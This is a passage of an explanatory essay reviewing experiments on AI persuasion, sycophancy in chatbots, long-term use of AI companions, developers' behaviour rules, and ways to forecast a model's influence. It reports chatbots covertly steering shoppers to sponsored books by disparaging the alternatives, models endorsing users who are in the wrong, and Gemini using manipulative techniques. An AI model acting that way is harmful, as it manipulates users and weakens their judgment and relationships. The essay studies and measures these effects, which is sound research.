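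Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailoring messages or making them interactive added little persuasive effect. They ran two experiments in the United States, one with 1,862 people on immigration and one with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's starting view. It wrote a generic message, wrote one tailored to the participant's background, debated the participant over six turns, or interviewed them over six turns to encourage them to persuade themselves. Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and the interview was often the weakest.

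The two studies' results on tailoring conflict less than they seem to. Argyle and colleagues had about 310 people per condition in each experiment, enough to reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they would almost certainly have missed a gain of 0.43.

Their result for interaction is harder to explain, but the designs differ in several ways that could matter:

- The written messages of Argyle and colleagues had smaller effects to begin with. If conversation increased a 2.5-point effect by half, the gain would be 1.25 points, which their experiments could easily miss. If it increased a 4-point effect by half, they would probably have noticed.
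- They checked that the core arguments were much the same in every condition, because they wanted to isolate interaction, and they told the interviewing model not to introduce new arguments at all. If conversation persuades mainly by supplying more facts, this design would remove much of its advantage.
- They averaged three questions about a whole policy area, such as how many immigrants the country should admit. Hackenburg and colleagues asked about statements expressing the position the model had argued for, which a few relevant facts could move more easily.
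- They used one model and only two issues, which is too few to give a reliable average.

Participants' starting views can't explain the smaller effects. In the study by Argyle and colleagues, every participant faced arguments against their own opinion, and in the British study, people who initially disagreed changed their views more than average.

A yoked experiment could settle much of this. One group would argue with the model, another would read those conversations, and a third would read a message containing the same facts. The meta-analysis of AI and human persuaders also pointed to an advantage for conversation, but it included only 12 comparisons.

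### Selling books in a chat

A shopping assistant can influence people without seeming to argue with them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked one in five of the books on offer as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

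| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Identified what was promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The last column is an accuracy score, which counts people who noticed no promotion as zero. Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. Telling the model to persuade raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by 34 percentage points, so a forecaster would learn much more from the model's instructions than from knowing the shop uses a chatbot.

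Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels are not enough to protect shoppers. The label's effect was not statistically significant, but its rough 95% interval runs from a 12-point drop in sponsored choices to a 1-point rise, so labels could still help a fair amount. The labelled condition also ran about three weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants.

People are relatively easy to persuade when choosing a book, because most have no firm view about thousands of unfamiliar titles and a wrong choice matters little. The same instruction would probably have a smaller effect on which mortgage they took out. Participants in every condition were about equally willing to turn down a dollar to keep their book, and only around 5% (net) of those who had talked to a persuasive model changed their minds when they learned what it had been doing.

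The transcripts suggest that the models succeeded partly by making the alternatives less appealing. People chose sponsored books more often when the model expressed more doubts about the others or described them flatly. But as in the Google DeepMind study, the researchers did not control when the models used these techniques, so the techniques may not have caused the extra sales.

### Models that take the user's side

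Unlike a novel, which presents the same moral view to every reader, a chatbot may support whoever is talking to it, which researchers call sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, selecting only posts where the forum had ruled against the author. The models sided with the author in 51% of cases on average. The human figure of 0% is a result of the selection.

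They then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict and discuss it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than those who talked to the critical model, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 50% of the endorsing model's group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the critical model's group. Two further experiments with imagined conflicts had similar results.

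When a chatbot agrees with each user, its influence can disappear from an average. Suppose two sisters disagree about whether to donate their father's organs, and each asks the same chatbot. If it tells each that she is right, the sister in favour may move one point towards donation on an opinion scale, and the other one point away. Their average opinion doesn't change, but they are now two points further apart. An evaluator would find the effect only by measuring movement relative to each person's starting view.

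Cheng and colleagues found similar effects across demographic groups and personalities, and suggest that almost anyone could be susceptible. But even when group averages are similar, people within each group can respond very differently.

Cheng and colleagues compared the sycophantic model with a critical one, so some of the difference may come from people who softened after hearing criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in a study of 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic model had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, whether people felt in the right and wanted to apologise, so both results could be correct. But a company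 replacing a neutral assistant with a flattering one shouldn't assume an effect as large as the one Cheng and colleagues found.

### Weeks and months of use

In the main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 Americans either had no AI conversations or discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model. People felt more understood by the sycophantic model as the weeks passed, even though it kept no record of earlier conversations. A single-session study would have missed this change. By the end, people who had used the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with others.

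What people talk about also affects the long-term result. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to a model for five minutes a day (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*). Participants came to prefer talking to AI over people about personal issues, but only when the conversations turned personal. In the same researchers' shorter experiments, people rated AI support as better than human support only if they had chosen AI. Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, whichever they had originally wanted. A chatbot can therefore change its future audience, so a forecast based on its first users can go out of date.

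Other effects fade over repeated conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long trial in which a model designed to seek a relationship with users improved their mood at first, but the improvement shrank and there was no lasting benefit to wellbeing. In another month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the share of participants' messages that agreed with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while their independent reasoning didn't measurably improve. Agreeing more often with an accurate model may be sensible, so the rise alone doesn't show that people had become too dependent.

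There is less evidence on whether moral change lasts. Lyu and colleagues found that changes in moral inclinations had partly faded after two weeks, whereas *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral ratings had grown over the same period. The latter experiment had only 53 participants, so the increase needs replication.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), the longest of these studies, followed users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. It links sustained AI companionship with lower wellbeing and less contact with other people. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They adjusted for the 63% who dropped out, but that adjustment depends on assumptions about why people left. They also didn't assign anyone to use the app, so people whose friendships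 were already failing may have used it more.

A forecaster can't estimate the effect of repeated conversations by multiplying the effect of one by their number, because some of the effect may fade between them. Suppose a weekly chat adds 3 points to someone's support for a policy, and a fixed share of the total fades before the next chat. The effect will level off at 30 points if a tenth fades each week, but at only 6 if half does. The one-month results of Hackenburg and colleagues are consistent with a weekly loss of about a fifth, which gives 15 points. All three figures assume that later conversations are as persuasive as the first, and none of these experiments tested whether political persuasion accumulates this way.

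### An author's control and a developer's rules

A novelist has little control over who reads her book but chooses every word of it, whereas a developer shapes all of a model's words through training but chooses hardly any of them in a particular conversation. The documents in which developers describe how their models should behave are the closest equivalent to an author's stated intentions.

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic also wants it to avoid flattery and to help people reason for themselves, partly because a model that talks to so many people could have an outsized influence on society. In its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly tells its models not to flatter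 users or steer them in pursuit of the model's own agenda.

These rules mostly cover how a model may influence people, whereas a novel's prescribed response is the reaction readers are meant to end up with. A critic can infer that a story is meant to make readers side with the girl who needs a kidney, but she can't infer from either document whether a user who asks about presumed consent will end up for or against it. Both companies also let their models write persuasive essays on request, so a model could follow the rules and still help a campaign change many people's minds.

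A model may also behave in ways its developer did not intend, whereas a published novel contains exactly what its author approved. OpenAI had already told its models not to be sycophantic when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. Developers' written rules are still useful to an evaluator, who can turn each one into something to count, such as how often a model sides with users who are clearly in the wrong.

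### What can still be forecast

An evaluator who samples users well can forecast how often a model will do something across many of them, even though she can't predict the seventh reply in a conversation that hasn't started. With 2,000 forum posts, an estimate that a model endorses a post's author 51% of the time has a margin of error of about 2 points. That margin applies only to similar posts, and people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel may describe it differently from people who ask an internet forum.

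Real conversations are the best source of realistic opening messages. If users have agreed, a developer can give their first messages to a new model and see how it replies. The developer can't reuse the later messages, because users wrote them in response to the old model. Another model can play the user from then on, but simulated users can behave differently from real ones. In tests by Akbulut and colleagues, Gemini used manipulative techniques about twice as often with simulated users as with real ones. A developer could correct the simulated rate using a few hundred conversations with recruited people, as with simulated survey answers.

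Counting certain behaviours may also help forecast how persuasive a model will be. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of checkable claims per conversation explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across their conditions. When they compared the models' strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. An evaluator could therefore make a rough forecast by counting claims in simulated conversations before recruiting participants. The relationship may hold only for political argument, since the models in the bookshop used less analytical language for the books they were promoting.

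To forecast the average effect on a new audience, the evaluator needs to know how often each kind of person has each kind of conversation, and how much those conversations change their views. In the example with two transcripts, people who trust doctors moved by 6.2 points on average and people who don't moved by −0.2. If three quarters of a new audience distrust doctors, the forecast is 0.25 × 6.2 + 0.75 × (−0.2), or 1.4 points, compared with 3 points for the old audience. This assumes that people in the new audience raise the same worries as similar people in the old one, and respond to the answers in the same way.

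She could add a prediction interval using the errors of earlier forecasts, as for written messages, but each earlier case would have to be a whole set of conversations with one model, under one set of instructions, about one topic. A model update can make those cases a poor guide, even if the product keeps its name. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart. Their persuasive effects differed by 3.5 points, which is more than GPT-4o gained from holding a conversation instead of presenting a written message.
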